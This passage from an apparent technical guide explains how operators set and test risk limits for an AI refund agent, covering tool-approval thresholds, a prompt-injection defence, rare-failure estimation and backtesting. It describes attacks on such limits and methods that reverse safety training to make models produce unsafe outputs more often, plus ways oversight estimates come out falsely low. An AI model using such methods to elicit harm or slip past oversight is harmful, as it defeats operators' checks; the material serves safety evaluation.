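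Their own design, which they have not tested in experiments, has a language model decide which tools an agent may use. Each tool has a preset risk score, and a request goes to a person if either the risk or the model's uncertainty is above a threshold. In their example, changing a firewall scores 9.5 out of 10 against a threshold of 8, so it needs approval however confident the model is. An attacker can't get past this rule by manipulating only the model's confidence. However, the language model also calculates the overall risk from the preset scores. Ordinary code could instead take the highest score, and a customer's message couldn't change the result.

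CORA's defence keeps the user's original goal fixed and treats any text on the screen as evidence rather than instructions. In the test on 1,075 steps with a threshold of 0.7, this cut harmful executions from 5.58% of proposed actions to 1.30%. Without the defence, the threshold had to drop from 0.952 to 0.378 to stay within the 5% target. The defence doesn't help when the user is the attacker, because it then protects a harmful goal.

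If a limit tightens after errors, an attacker can also cause errors on purpose until the system blocks everyone. The retailer can reduce this risk, and the risk from retries, by limiting how many times each customer may try. With three attempts instead of 20, a hostile customer's chance of success falls from 64% to 14%, unless the customer can open more accounts.

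## Measuring rare failures by sampling the model

A retailer can estimate how often its agent gets bulk refunds wrong by running the agent many times on test recall notices in a copy of its payment system. It doesn't need to ask the agent for its confidence or wait for real errors. The same notice can lead to different results because a language model picks each token at random, using the probabilities it has computed. The retailer then labels each run with a detector, which is any check that determines whether the run failed. If the retailer wrote the notices itself, it knows which customers are owed money and can compare the payments with that list. The share of runs that fail is an estimate of the failure rate.

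Unlike agreement between samples, this method can reveal a mistake that the agent makes every time, because the detector compares each run with the right answer instead of with other runs.

### The cost of counting failures

The accuracy of plain sampling depends on the number of failures observed. With *k* failures, the standard error is about 1/√*k* of the estimate, so a standard error of 10% requires about 100 failures. If the agent fails once in 100,000 runs, observing that many takes about 10 million runs. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) note in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that a failure rate of one in a billion would require about 100 billion runs.

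Measuring a rate of 0.01%, the retailer's limit for bulk refunds, takes a million runs. If each run costs ten cents, the bill is $100,000, twice the loss from one wrong bulk refund.

Showing only that the failure rate is below the limit is cheaper. This requires 29,956 bulk refunds without an error, which would take 288 years to collect from real cases but would cost about $3,000 as test runs. However, the agent must be much safer than the limit to pass reliably. If its true failure rate is 0.005%, it has only a 22% chance of completing that many runs without a failure.

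Finding no failures in a smaller test is much weaker evidence that failures are rare. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites a study that found no misgrading by a version of OpenAI's o4-mini in 2,800 runs. At 95% confidence, the true misgrading rate could still be as high as 0.11%.

Failures can also be rare for two reasons. An agent might fail once in 10,000 runs on every recall notice, or fail every time on one notice in 10,000. Running it a million times on one ordinary notice would measure the first kind of failure but miss the second.

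Wu and Hilton began work on this problem for language models with *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2025), which looked at rare inputs. According to Yang and colleagues, Wu and Hilton estimated how often a random input makes a particular token the model's most likely next token. They used the model's gradients and a random search to find such inputs. Later methods cover longer outputs and broader kinds of behaviour.

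### Extrapolating from the riskiest requests

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a small set of requests to forecast what will happen with a much larger one. Their method has five steps:

1. Draw a test set of requests from the same source as the future ones.
2. For each request, estimate the probability *p* that a single response shows the unwanted behaviour. This is the request's elicitation probability. It comes from the token probabilities if the behaviour is one exact text, and otherwise from sampling many responses.
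3. Convert each *p* into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), which is higher for riskier requests.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit the straight line ln *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*, where *S*(ψ) is the share of requests that score above ψ.
5. Extend the line to the share 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of future requests. The score at that point is

ψ(*n*) = −(ln *n* + *b*) / *a*,

and converting it back gives a forecast of the highest elicitation probability among *n* requests. (The paper prints a minus sign before *b*, but the formula follows from the line only with a plus.)

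The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which shows that under fairly general conditions the largest of many random values follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, for which the line is approximately straight at high scores. The negative logarithm of the highest probability then falls as a power of *n*.

Suppose the retailer estimates, for each of 1,000 complaints, the chance that the agent pays ten times too much. The riskiest 1% have a chance of at least 10⁻⁸, and the riskiest 0.1% at least 10⁻⁶. Going from the riskiest in 100 to the riskiest in 1,000 therefore multiplies the exponent by 0.75. If this pattern continues, the riskiest of 10,000 complaints will have a chance of about 10⁻⁴·⁵, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 10⁻³·⁴, or one in 2,400. Running each of the 1,000 complaints once would almost certainly have found no such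 overpayments.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have been much further off. The forecast was too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a normal curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time, which suggests that typical requests are a poor guide to the riskiest ones.

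These figures concern the probability of one specific text. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword. The average error was a factor of 1.5, but 100 to 500 samples per request can detect only fairly high probabilities.

They also forecast the chance of at least one bad response across all requests, which is 1 minus the product of every (1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of a bad response to a given request. This combined chance can be high even if no single request is dangerous. For 100,000 complaints that each carry a one-in-a-million risk, it is 9.5%. Forecasts of this combined chance from 1,000 requests were off by a factor of 20 on average.

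The method assumes that future requests come from the same distribution as the test set. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt and that users may take a model into new settings. Except for some simulated totals, they tested forecasts for at most 1,000 times as many requests as they had sampled. They leave uncertainty ranges to later work. At two bulk refunds a week, the retailer would need nearly ten years to collect 1,000 real recall notices. It could write its own notices, but they might not resemble the ones suppliers send.

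### How importance sampling works

For a fixed input, an operator can save runs by sampling from a modified model that fails more often, then correcting for the change. This is called importance sampling, and the modified model is called the proposal. Each failure counts in proportion to how likely the original model was to produce it:

estimated rate = (1/*N*) × sum over failed runs of (probability under the original model / probability under the proposal).

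Suppose the agent picks the wrong batch in one run out of 50,000, or 0.002%, and a modified version does so in 20% of runs. Each failure of the modified version is then weighted by 0.002% / 20%, or 1/10,000. If about 200 of 1,000 modified runs fail, the estimated failure rate for the original agent is 200 × 1/10,000 / 1,000, or 0.002%, with a standard error of about 6% of that rate. Sampling the original agent directly would need 12.5 million runs to be as accurate.

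The retailer doesn't need to know the 0.002% in advance. Both models assign a probability to every token, so it can multiply these along each failed run and divide one product by the other. In practice the weights vary between runs, and the estimate gets worse as they become more uneven. For a proposal that fails in a share *r* of runs, Yang and colleagues give the squared relative error as

((1 − *r*) + *D*) / (*r* × *N*),

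where *D* measures how unevenly the proposal has raised the probabilities of different failures. In the example, *r* is 0.2 and *D* is zero.

### Making failures more common

A proposal distribution has to make failures frequent while keeping their relative probabilities about the same. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell and colleagues build one by adding a vector to the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally for each token. Yang and colleagues report that this reduced the number of samples needed by a factor of 10 to 20 for harmful outputs with probabilities around 0.01%. But the method needs examples of the behaviour to find the vector, and some actual failures to calibrate it.

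Yang and colleagues' own method, iterative unalignment, changes the model's weights and needs no examples. It trains a small add-on to the model that raises a surrogate, a smooth score that tends to increase when failure becomes more likely. If the failure is an agent gaining extra permissions and deleting a database, the surrogate could reward writing the delete command. A penalty keeps the token probabilities of the modified model, called the proposal, near the original's, and training tightens this penalty when the observed importance weights become too uneven. After 300 rounds, Yang and colleagues freeze the proposal and draw new samples for the estimate.

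Amplify-locate-estimate, the method of Reichherzer and colleagues, uses a model before and after safety training. If the training made a token less likely, reversing the change makes it more likely:

log *p*(token) = log *p*(before) + α × [log *p*(before) − log *p*(after)] + a constant.

Setting α to −1 gives the trained model, 0 gives the earlier one, and positive values go further in the unsafe direction. If training cut a token's probability from 1% to 0.1%, then α = 1 raises it to about 9%. The method chooses α by trying several values and tracking how far the outputs drift from the earlier model's, which requires no labels. It then labels one batch of about 1,000 runs at the chosen value.

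That batch gives two estimates, one from ordinary importance sampling and one from extrapolating the batch's failure rate. The slope used to extrapolate comes from how quickly the probability of each failed output changes with α. In the researchers' main example, 124 of 1,024 runs failed at α = 4.5. With a slope of 1.5 (an invented figure), the trained model's rate would be 12.1% × e^(−5.5 × 1.5), or about 0.003%. With a slope of 1.7 it would be a third of that, so small errors in the slope can change the estimate substantially.

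In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) leave the model unchanged but control which partial texts it continues. At intervals, they group these texts by the model's activations, and later by a score for harm, and give each group about the same number of continuations. Suppose 98 of 100 partial texts look ordinary and two look risky, and each has a weight of 1%. The method continues 50 copies from each group, so the risky texts' combined weight of 2% is split among 50 copies, or 0.04% each. If five of those copies and no others end in failure, the estimated failure rate is 0.2%. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average however they form the groups, though bad groups make it very noisy.

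The tests of these three methods differ greatly in how rare the failures were and how well the researchers knew the true rates.

| | Models | Failure rates | Saving over plain sampling | Source of the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2 (2.6 billion parameters) | Down to one in a billion | Median of 5,670 times for single-token events rarer than one in 10 million, including training | Mostly next-token probabilities |
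| Reichherzer and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Down to about one in 100,000 | About 1,000 labelled runs, plus an unlabelled scan, where counting can take hundreds of thousands | Plain sampling, with at least five failures |
| Liu and colleagues | TinyStories-33M | About one in 80,000 | At most 2.2 times on the main prompt | About a million plain samples |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.25% to 3.8% | Not given for the main results | 10,000 plain samples |

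Yang and colleagues have the most reliable check, but only because their events are simple. Most consist of one chosen token appearing in a text of up to 50 tokens. At each step, the model assigns a probability to that token coming next. Adding up these probabilities until the token first appears gives an estimate of its rate that is correct on average, even if the token never appears in the sampled text. This method can't be used for a wrong bulk refund, because no single token makes a refund wrong.

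The saving in computation also depends on how rare the event is. For three words appearing in order at a rate of about 0.01%, the method used more than twice as much computation as plain sampling, because training used more than it saved. At about one in 800,000, the method used 35 times less. These comparisons required 95% of estimates to be within a factor of ten of the true value. Plain sampling may therefore use less computation at the retailer's limit.

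Liu and colleagues' best estimates for TinyStories were within about 4% of their reference rate, but that rate is based on only about 13 failures, so its standard error is about 28%. Reichherzer and colleagues' results are more informative. Of their 41 extrapolated estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the direct counts.

Another approach doesn't need access to a model's internals. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) repeatedly rewrote a text from a random point onwards, and accepted or rejected each new ending according to a score. The texts gradually became more extreme, and the researchers corrected for this drift. They used this method to estimate how often TinyStories-8M, a model trained on children's stories, writes something very hard to read. For the most extreme texts, they had no independent rates to check their estimates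 against, and some of those estimates changed greatly when they doubled the number of steps. When Yang and colleagues tried the approach on events with known rates, it found none rarer than about one in 100,000.

### How an estimate can be falsely low

Importance sampling gives the correct failure rate on average if the proposal can produce every failure that the original model can. But if the proposal almost never produces some of those failures, the estimate will usually be too low.

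Suppose the refund agent also pays the whole customer list twice in 0.048% of runs, so its true failure rate is 0.05%, five times the limit. The modified version still picks the wrong batch in 20% of runs, but pays twice in only 0.001%. In 1,000 runs, the retailer has a 99% chance of seeing no double payments. If it sees none, it will estimate a rate of about 0.002%, which is 25 times too low and well within the limit. In the other 1% of cases, a double payment appears with a weight of 48 and raises the estimate to about 4.8%.

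The usual error calculation doesn't reveal the problem. The 200 observed failures all have the same weight, so the retailer would calculate *D* as zero and report a standard error of about 6% of the rate. *D* is actually about 18,000, which makes the true standard error about 960% of the rate. Yang and colleagues call this under-coverage, and warn that equal weights among the observed failures can't show that a proposal has covered the unobserved ones.

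Reichherzer and colleagues observed this on programming tasks where code could be insecure in several ways. In one task, direct counting gave a failure rate of 0.012%, but importance sampling gave a rate 77 times lower, with a 95% interval of about 50 to 120 times lower. An operator with a 0.01% limit who relied on importance sampling would have approved the model even though it exceeded the limit. None of the failing programs found by direct counting appeared among the failures in the amplified batch.

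Extrapolation did much better on that task, with an estimate only 31% too high. It doesn't have to reproduce every failure, but it relies on the slope staying roughly constant. Its estimate was too low by a factor of eight on another task, and too high by a factor of five on the first task for a version of the model from earlier in training. A large gap between the two estimates is therefore a useful warning, but agreement doesn't prove that either is right.

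A proposal can also become outdated when the definition of failure changes. Liu and colleagues built proposals for very toxic stories, then reused the samples to estimate the rate of moderately toxic ones. These estimates were about 60% too low. Estimates from weighted ensembles that used the model's activations were within about 2%, because their samples all came from the original model.

Errors in the detector affect every method, including plain sampling. If the detector misses half the failures, the estimate is half the true rate. If it wrongly flags one in every 1,000 correct refunds, a true rate of 0.01% looks like 0.11%. It also can't count harms that nobody has defined.

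### From short texts to agents

The tests by Jones, Yang, Reichherzer, Liu and Dorman all used single responses or short texts rather than agents that call tools over many steps. Yang and colleagues cite agents as their motivation, but their longest texts had 50 tokens, while a 50-step bulk refund could easily take 5,000.

Long runs are a particular problem for importance sampling because the weight of a run is a product over its tokens. If the two models' probabilities differ by 10% in the same direction at every token, the weight changes by a factor of about 117 over 50 tokens and about 10²⁰⁷ over 5,000. A good proposal would change probabilities mainly at the few tokens that matter, such as the batch number. It is not yet known whether training can find such a proposal for a long task.

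Tool results don't add to this problem if the tools respond the same way to both models, because the probabilities of the results cancel out of the ratio. But the retailer needs a test system that it can reset thousands of times, with simulated customers and suppliers who behave like real ones.

Access is another obstacle. Iterative unalignment needs the model's weights, weighted ensembles with activations need its internal states, and amplify-locate-estimate needs every token probability from two versions of the model. A retailer that uses a model through a company's interface usually has none of these, so the developer would have to make the estimate, but the developer may not know what the retailer's recall notices look like.

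### Using a sampled rate in an action limit

If the retailer has a cheap, reliable detector that works on live refunds, it should check each refund before paying it. Sampling is more useful when the detector works only in tests, where the retailer already knows the right answer. The retailer can then use the measured failure rate as *p* in the rule *p* ≤ *c* / *L* for a whole class of actions.

Sampling can also check the agent's stated confidence. Suppose the agent gives bulk refunds a 99.999% chance of being right. That implies a risk of 0.001%, which is below the retailer's 0.01% limit and would let it automate them all. But if 300 of a million test runs fail, the measured risk is 0.03%, which is 30 times the implied risk and three times the limit, so the retailer should keep sending bulk refunds to a person.

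An estimate close to the limit needs a safety margin. After training, Yang and colleagues needed only 128 samples per estimate, but for events rarer than one in 10 million on GPT-2 Small, 95% of their estimates were within about a factor of 15 of the truth. With errors of that size, the retailer should treat the risk as under 0.01% only if the estimate is below about 0.0007%. This margin wouldn't protect the retailer from a kind of failure that the proposal never produces.

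The retailer can't tell from the failure rate for a class of actions which refunds in that class are dangerous. It could sample separately for each recall notice, but 1,000 runs at ten cents each would cost $100, while a person can review the refund for $5. Even the $3,000 test of the whole class costs more than five years of reviews, and the retailer would have to repeat it whenever it changed the model or its instructions. The test makes more sense for a software company that supplies the same agent to a thousand retailers, if their recall notices are similar enough for one test set to represent them.

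## How to backtest a limit

Once the refund agent is running, the retailer can backtest its limit, which means statistically comparing the predicted losses with the losses that followed. Banks have the most practice with backtests because their capital requirements have depended partly on the results since 1998. Their tests start with exceptions, which are cases where the loss was larger than predicted.

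The retailer's one-day Value-at-Risk at 99% is $1,200, so an exception is a day when wrong refunds cost more than that. The retailer should expect 2.5 exceptions over 250 days.

### Counting exceptions

Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, proposed the standard test of this count. For *x* exceptions in *T* days and an allowed rate of *p*, the statistic is

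2 × ln[ ((1 − *x*/*T*) / (1 − *p*))^(*T* − *x*) × ((*x*/*T*) / *p*)^*x* ].

The test statistic is zero when the observed share of exceptions equals *p*, and it grows as the share moves away from *p*. If the Value-at-Risk is correct, the statistic exceeds 3.84 in roughly 5% of samples. With *T* at 250 and *p* at 1%, four exceptions give 0.77, seven give 5.50 and ten give 12.96. The retailer would therefore reject its $1,200 figure as too low after seven exceptions.

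A year of data often isn't enough to detect a bad estimate. Campbell (2005), in *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures*, reports that if the true exception rate is 3% instead of 1%, the test detects it 65% of the time with one year of data and roughly 90% with two. (He gives the 65% for a threshold of eight exceptions, but by the binomial formula it belongs to seven. With eight, the chance is 50%.)

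The Basel Committee, an international body of bank supervisors, deals with this weakness by using three zones instead of one threshold. Its *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* puts a bank in the green zone with up to four exceptions in 250 days, in the amber zone with five to nine, and in the red zone with ten or more. (Amber used to be called yellow.) The binomial distribution gives the chance of landing in each zone:

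| True share of days with an exception | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (the model is right) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A correct model leaves the green zone about 11% of the time, and a model with twice the allowed exceptions stays in it about 44% of the time. Moving the boundary to reduce one of these errors increases the other. In the amber zone, the supervisor asks the bank for more information, and the multiplier on the bank's capital requirement rises from 1.50 to between 1.70 and 1.92. In the red zone, the multiplier is 2.00.

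More data would help, but the retailer would need about 1,300 days of it, or three and a half years, to have a 90% chance of detecting a 2% exception rate with at most a 5% chance of rejecting a correct model.

### Exceptions that come in clusters

These probabilities assume that exceptions on different days are independent, as the Basle Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) acknowledges. But if a fraud ring discovers a complaint that always gets a refund, the retailer may have exceptions several days in a row.

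Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating Interval Forecasts*, argued that a forecast should be right given what the forecaster knew at the time, as well as right on average. His test for clusters compares the exception rate on days that follow an exception with the rate on other days. Let *n*₀₁ be the number of times an exception followed a normal day, *n*₁₁ the number of times it followed another exception, and *n*₀₀ and *n*₁₀ the corresponding counts for normal days. *Data-Driven Risk Measurement by SV-GARCH-EVT Model* (2022) gives the statistic as

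−2 × ln[ (1 − π)^(*n*₀₀ + *n*₁₀) × π^(*n*₀₁ + *n*₁₁) / ((1 − π₀)^*n*₀₀ × π₀^*n*₀₁ × (1 − π₁)^*n*₁₀ × π₁^*n*₁₁) ],

where π is the overall exception rate, π₀ the rate after a normal day and π₁ the rate after an exception. The cut-off is again 3.84.

Suppose the retailer has four exceptions in 250 days. If they are spread out, the statistic is 0.13. If they fall on four consecutive days in the middle of the year, π₀ is 1/245, π₁ is 3/4 and the statistic is 23.5. In both cases, Kupiec's test gives 0.77 and the retailer is in the green zone.

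Adding Kupiec's statistic to Christoffersen's gives a joint test with a cut-off of 5.99. It can detect both faults, but it is slightly worse at detecting either one than the test designed for that fault. In one of Campbell's examples, where exceptions cluster but have the right overall frequency, the joint test detects the problem 50% of the time and the cluster test 56%. Campbell also warns that the cluster test compares only neighbouring days. If the retailer's exceptions tend to recur a week apart because a promotion runs every Friday, the retailer has to test for a seven-day gap.

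Even the joint test can miss a wrong model. Lopez (1998), in *Methods for Evaluating Value-at-Risk Estimates*, simulated a portfolio and tested seven incorrect models of its risk. The joint test rejected one of them in 92% of simulations and another in only 7%, barely above its 5% false-alarm rate. The second model was close to the true one, so missing it may not have mattered much. But the test's rejection rate was also only 25% for a model that ignored all changes in volatility.

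### Measuring the size of losses

A $50,000 loss from a wrong bulk refund counts as one exception, the same as a day with losses of $1,201. Lopez proposed a score that accounts for the size of losses by adding the square of the excess loss to each exception. In a comparison with the model that the joint test had nearly missed, the true model scored better in 75% of simulations, compared with 52% when the score only counted exceptions. However, one overcautious model always scored better than the true one on both scores. Used alone, such a score has the same weakness as a risk target, which a limit can meet by blocking everything.

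Expected shortfall, the average loss beyond the Value-at-Risk, leads to a more direct test. Acerbi and Székely proposed several in 2014, and one of them uses the statistic

*Z* = 1 − (total loss on exception days) / (*T* × *p* × expected shortfall).

The denominator is the total loss that the forecasts imply, so *Z* averages zero if the forecasts are right and is negative if losses are larger. Suppose the retailer forecasts an expected shortfall of $1,500. Over 250 days, its losses on exception days should total 250 × 1% × $1,500, or $3,750. It has only two exceptions, but one costs $1,300 and the other, which includes a wrong bulk refund, costs $50,900. *Z* is then −12.9, even though two exceptions are fewer than the 2.5 expected. The retailer finds the cut-off by simulating losses from its own forecast distribution, so it needs the whole distribution, not just the two figures.

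Another way to get more from the same days is to use losses that are less extreme. Campbell describes Pearson's *Q* test, which sorts days into bands by how extreme the forecast makes each loss, then compares the counts:

*Q* = sum over bands of (observed − expected)² / expected.

Over 250 days, the retailer should see 2.5 days in the worst 1% of its forecast distribution, 10 in the next 4%, 12.5 in the next 5% and 225 in the rest. If it sees 4, 18, 20 and 208, *Q* is 13.1, well above the cut-off of 7.8 for four bands. The four exceptions alone would have left it in the green zone. But the gains were modest in Campbell's simulations, where *Q* raised the detection rate for the least accurate of three models from 25.5% to 33.3%. As with the wind forecasts, good results in the middle bands are only indirect evidence about the tail.

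### Tests that allow constant checking

Kupiec's test, like any test with a fixed sample size, raises too many false alarms if the retailer runs it every evening and acts on the first bad result. *On E-Backtesting* (2026) lists fixed sample sizes, restrictive assumptions and error rates that hold only for large samples among the weaknesses of older tests of expected shortfall. It builds on a method by Wang, Wang and Ziegel that avoids these problems by treating the backtest as a bet against the forecast, much like the running bets in Khosravi and Huo's limit.

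Each day, the method computes an e-value, a non-negative number that averages at most 1 if the forecasts are right:

*e* = max(loss − Value-at-Risk, 0) / (*p* × (expected shortfall − Value-at-Risk)).

The retailer starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it each day by 1 − λ + λ × *e*, where λ is the share of the stake put at risk. If the forecasts are right, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, for the same reason as with Khosravi and Huo's bets. The retailer can check the stake every evening and reject the forecasts if it reaches 20.

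With a Value-at-Risk of $1,200 and an expected shortfall of $1,500, *e* is the loss above $1,200 divided by $3. If λ is 1%, a day without an exception multiplies the stake by 0.99, a $1,300 loss multiplies it by 1.32, and a $50,900 loss multiplies it by 167. After 100 days without an exception, the stake has fallen from 1 to 0.37. If a wrong bulk refund loses $50,900 the next day, the stake rises to 61 and the retailer rejects the forecast that evening.

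λ affects how soon the test detects a problem, but not its false-alarm rate, as long as the retailer chooses each day's λ before seeing that day's loss. *E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models* (2026) extends the method to forecasters who report only an expected shortfall. Evidence accumulates more slowly in this case because the test has to allow for the missing value-at-risk forecast.

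### The arithmetic of rare failures

The daily tests work because the retailer has a new result every day and expects a few exceptions a year. For bulk refunds it expects none. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*,

which is the highest rate still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence. After a year of 104 clean bulk refunds, the rate could still be 2.8%, or 280 times the 0.01% limit. The same rule gives the earlier figure of about 30,000 clean trials, or nearly 290 years, to show that the rate is within the limit. If one of them fails, the numerator rises from 3 to 4.7 and the retailer needs about 47,400.

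A backtest of bulk refunds can show that the agent is unsafe much sooner than it can show that the agent is safe, which would take longer than any retailer will live. If the true failure rate were 0.01%, the chance of any failure in the first 104 bulk refunds would be about 1%, so one wrong bulk refund in the first year is strong evidence that the rate is higher. A failure in the first 513, which take almost five years, would still be evidence of a higher rate at the 5% level.

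Two papers made this argument about software in 1993. Butler and Finelli considered life-critical systems with a target of one failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, and concluded that no feasible amount of testing could confirm that a system met it. Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian reasoning. They pointed out that, without other evidence, a program that has run for some period without failure has only about an even chance of running equally long again without one. With a uniform prior over the failure rate, the retailer's 104 clean refunds give a 50.2% chance that the next 104 will also be clean.

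Butler and Finelli also considered combining several safeguards that are each easy to test. Confirming that the safeguards fail independently takes about as many trials as testing the combined system. Suppose the agent prepares a wrong customer list in at most one bulk refund in 100, and a separate checking program misses at most one wrong list in 100. Each figure takes only about 300 clean trials to establish. If the two fail independently, the combined rate is at most one in 10,000, but the same misprinted recall notice may cause both to fail.

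Littlewood and others later developed a partial answer called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor doesn't have to specify a whole prior, only a confidence θ that the failure rate is at or below some low level ε. The method then assumes the least favourable prior that fits this statement. It puts probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above the limit *p*\*. After *n* clean trials, the confidence that the rate is within the limit is at least

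θ(1 − ε)^*n* / [θ(1 − ε)^*n* + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*\*)^*n*].

Suppose the retailer is 90% confident beforehand that its agent gets at most one bulk refund in 100,000 wrong. It then reaches 95% confidence in the 0.01% limit after about 8,300 clean refunds, which takes 80 years instead of 288. If it starts out only 50% confident, it needs about 32,700, more than the simple rule requires. Most of the final confidence therefore has to come from something other than the trials. A proof or an exhaustive analysis of the code might justify 90% for a small piece of conventional software, but it is hard to see what would justify it for a language model.

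### What is missing from an agent's record

Unlike a bank, which learns its profit or loss every evening, the retailer often doesn't learn whether a refund was right, and the refunds with unknown outcomes aren't a random sample.

A blocked action has no outcome to check. If 40 refunds a day have an estimated risk above 12.5% and the system refuses them all, nobody finds out how many were correct, so the limit could be far too strict and still pass every backtest. Escalating the refunds to a reviewer solves much of this problem because the reviewer's decision labels each case, although a reviewer who sees the agent's risk estimate may be inclined to agree with it. If the system blocks actions instead, the retailer can have a person examine a random sample of them without executing any.

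Executed refunds need random audits too. A customer who gets $300 too much probably won't complain, so counting complaints underestimates the errors. If the retailer audits 30 randomly chosen refunds a day at $5 per audit, it will have audited 900 after a month. If 18 of those contain errors, the estimated error rate is 2%, with a 95% interval of about 1.2% to 3.1%. The retailer has to choose refunds randomly within each risk band and should record each refund's chance of being chosen. It can then audit risky refunds more often and still estimate the overall error rate by weighting each audited refund by the inverse of that chance.

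Harm can also surface late. If only 40% of errors are discovered within 30 days, last month's error rate will appear to be less than half the true rate. The simplest remedy is to leave each refund out of the backtest until a fixed period, such as 90 days, has passed. But the agent will propose another 90,000 refunds in that time.

Model updates cause the most trouble for rare failures, since a record of the old model may not apply to the new one. If the retailer changes models every three months, each version handles 26 bulk refunds, and a clean record never brings the upper bound below 11%. The operator may not know about a change. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, illustrates this with a support agent that routes 93% of tickets correctly on Monday and 71% on Wednesday, after the provider silently updates the model. Bhardwaj calculates that detecting a drop of ten percentage points takes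 about 100 test runs per scenario. Detecting a rise in wrong bulk refunds from 0.01% to 0.1%, with the same 5% and 10% error rates, would take about 5,300. Bhardwaj also recommends that tests return "inconclusive" when there are too few runs, so that nobody mistakes a lack of failures for a pass.

The retailer can count near misses, which happen more often than wrong payments. Suppose the agent prepares two wrong customer lists in a year of 104 bulk refunds, and a checking program catches both. To keep the rate of wrong payments at 0.01%, the program may miss at most 0.52% of wrong lists. The retailer can test this by planting about 575 errors, which would be enough if the program catches them all. The test takes days rather than centuries, but it answers Butler and Finelli's objection only if the planted errors are as hard to catch as the agent's real ones. The figure of two wrong lists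 is also very uncertain.

When banks backtest their trading desks, the Basel Committee has them count exceptions twice, once with the actual results and once with the results they would have had if end-of-day positions had stayed the same. The higher count applies, so an exception still counts even if a lucky trade the next morning reduced the actual loss. A retailer should likewise count a wrong refund that an employee canceled in time.

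### What replaying old logs can establish

A retailer that wants to change its limit could test the new one on old logs. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, work out how much such a replay can prove. They apply the new limit to each logged episode, step by step, until it first does something different from the old one. There are three possibilities:

- **The new limit never acts differently.** The logged outcome stands.
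- **The new limit ends the episode early.** Harm before that point still counts and later harm doesn't. The operator has to declare what a stop itself costs, since the log may contain none.
- **The new limit refuses an action and lets the agent try again.** The log can't show what the agent would have done next.

Replaying logs suits tests of a limit stricter than the one in force when the logs were collected, because the new limit would only stop the agent earlier. A looser limit would let the agent continue past the point where the log ends, so Zhao and colleagues advise operators to collect logs under the most permissive limit that is still safe.

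The log should also record when each harm occurred. In a test with an agent that ran commands on a computer, 300 held-out episodes were enough to certify that a stricter limit would keep the harm rate to at most 6.4%. Without the record of which step caused the harm, the certified maximum rose to 15.9%, because any harm in a stopped episode might have come before the stop. More episodes of the same kind would not have removed this ambiguity.

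For limits that allow retries, they saved the state of the computer before risky steps. They could then restart an episode at the point of refusal and run only the rest. They tried this with two limits on one log of 7,200 episodes:

| Estimated harm rate | Limit that intervened in 14% of episodes | Limit that intervened in 41% |
|---|---|---|
| Range possible from the log alone | 24.4% to 34.5% | 10.0% to 45.1% |
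| Treating every refusal as a stop | 24.5% | 10.0% |
| Rerunning the interrupted episodes | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Live runs | 28.8% | 16.5% |

The researchers had set a 25% ceiling for harm and a minimum success rate. The log alone wasn't enough to tell whether either limit met these conditions. An operator who treated refusals as stops would have approved the first limit, which exceeded the harm ceiling in live runs. The reruns led to the same decisions as the live runs, with about half the agent calls of a live test.

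Zhao and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of reruns. Let *q*₀ be the harm rate that the log settles, *m* the share of episodes it leaves open, *p* the harm rate in those, and γ the largest error from restarting them imperfectly. For a target *q*\*, the open episodes may have a harm rate of at most

*r* = (*q*\* − *q*₀) / *m* − γ.

A test that wrongly approves with probability at most α, and approves a safe change with probability at least 1 − β, needs on average at least

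kl(1 − β, α) / kl(*p*, *r*)

reruns, where kl is the relative entropy between two yes/no probabilities. Suppose the log settles a harm rate of 0.5% and leaves 10% of episodes open, of which 5% are harmful, and the target is 2%. With α at 5%, β at 10% and perfect restarts, the bound is 47 reruns, compared with 762 episodes for a live test. If γ is five percentage points, it rises to 142. At ten points or more, no valid test can reliably approve the change, however many reruns the operator pays for.

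This saving doesn't extend to bulk refunds. The bound assumes *q*₀ and *m* are known, and with a target of 0.01%, the retailer would need tens of thousands of logged episodes to estimate *q*₀ accurately enough.

The method also requires that nothing else changes and that the agent doesn't know about the new limit. When the agent's instructions mentioned the limit, the agent gave up more often than the replay had predicted. Switching to a new model is an even larger change. The new model reproduced none of 99 logged episodes, so the old log could not show how a limit would affect it. The tests used models from only one family, and the agents did not try to evade oversight.

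### A backtest for the refund agent

The retailer needs a record for every proposed refund, including those the agent doesn't carry out:

- the time, the type of refund and the amount
- the versions of the model, its instructions, its tools and the estimator
- the estimated risk before the decision, the threshold, and whether the system executed, escalated or blocked the refund
- the chance that the case had of being audited, and whether it was
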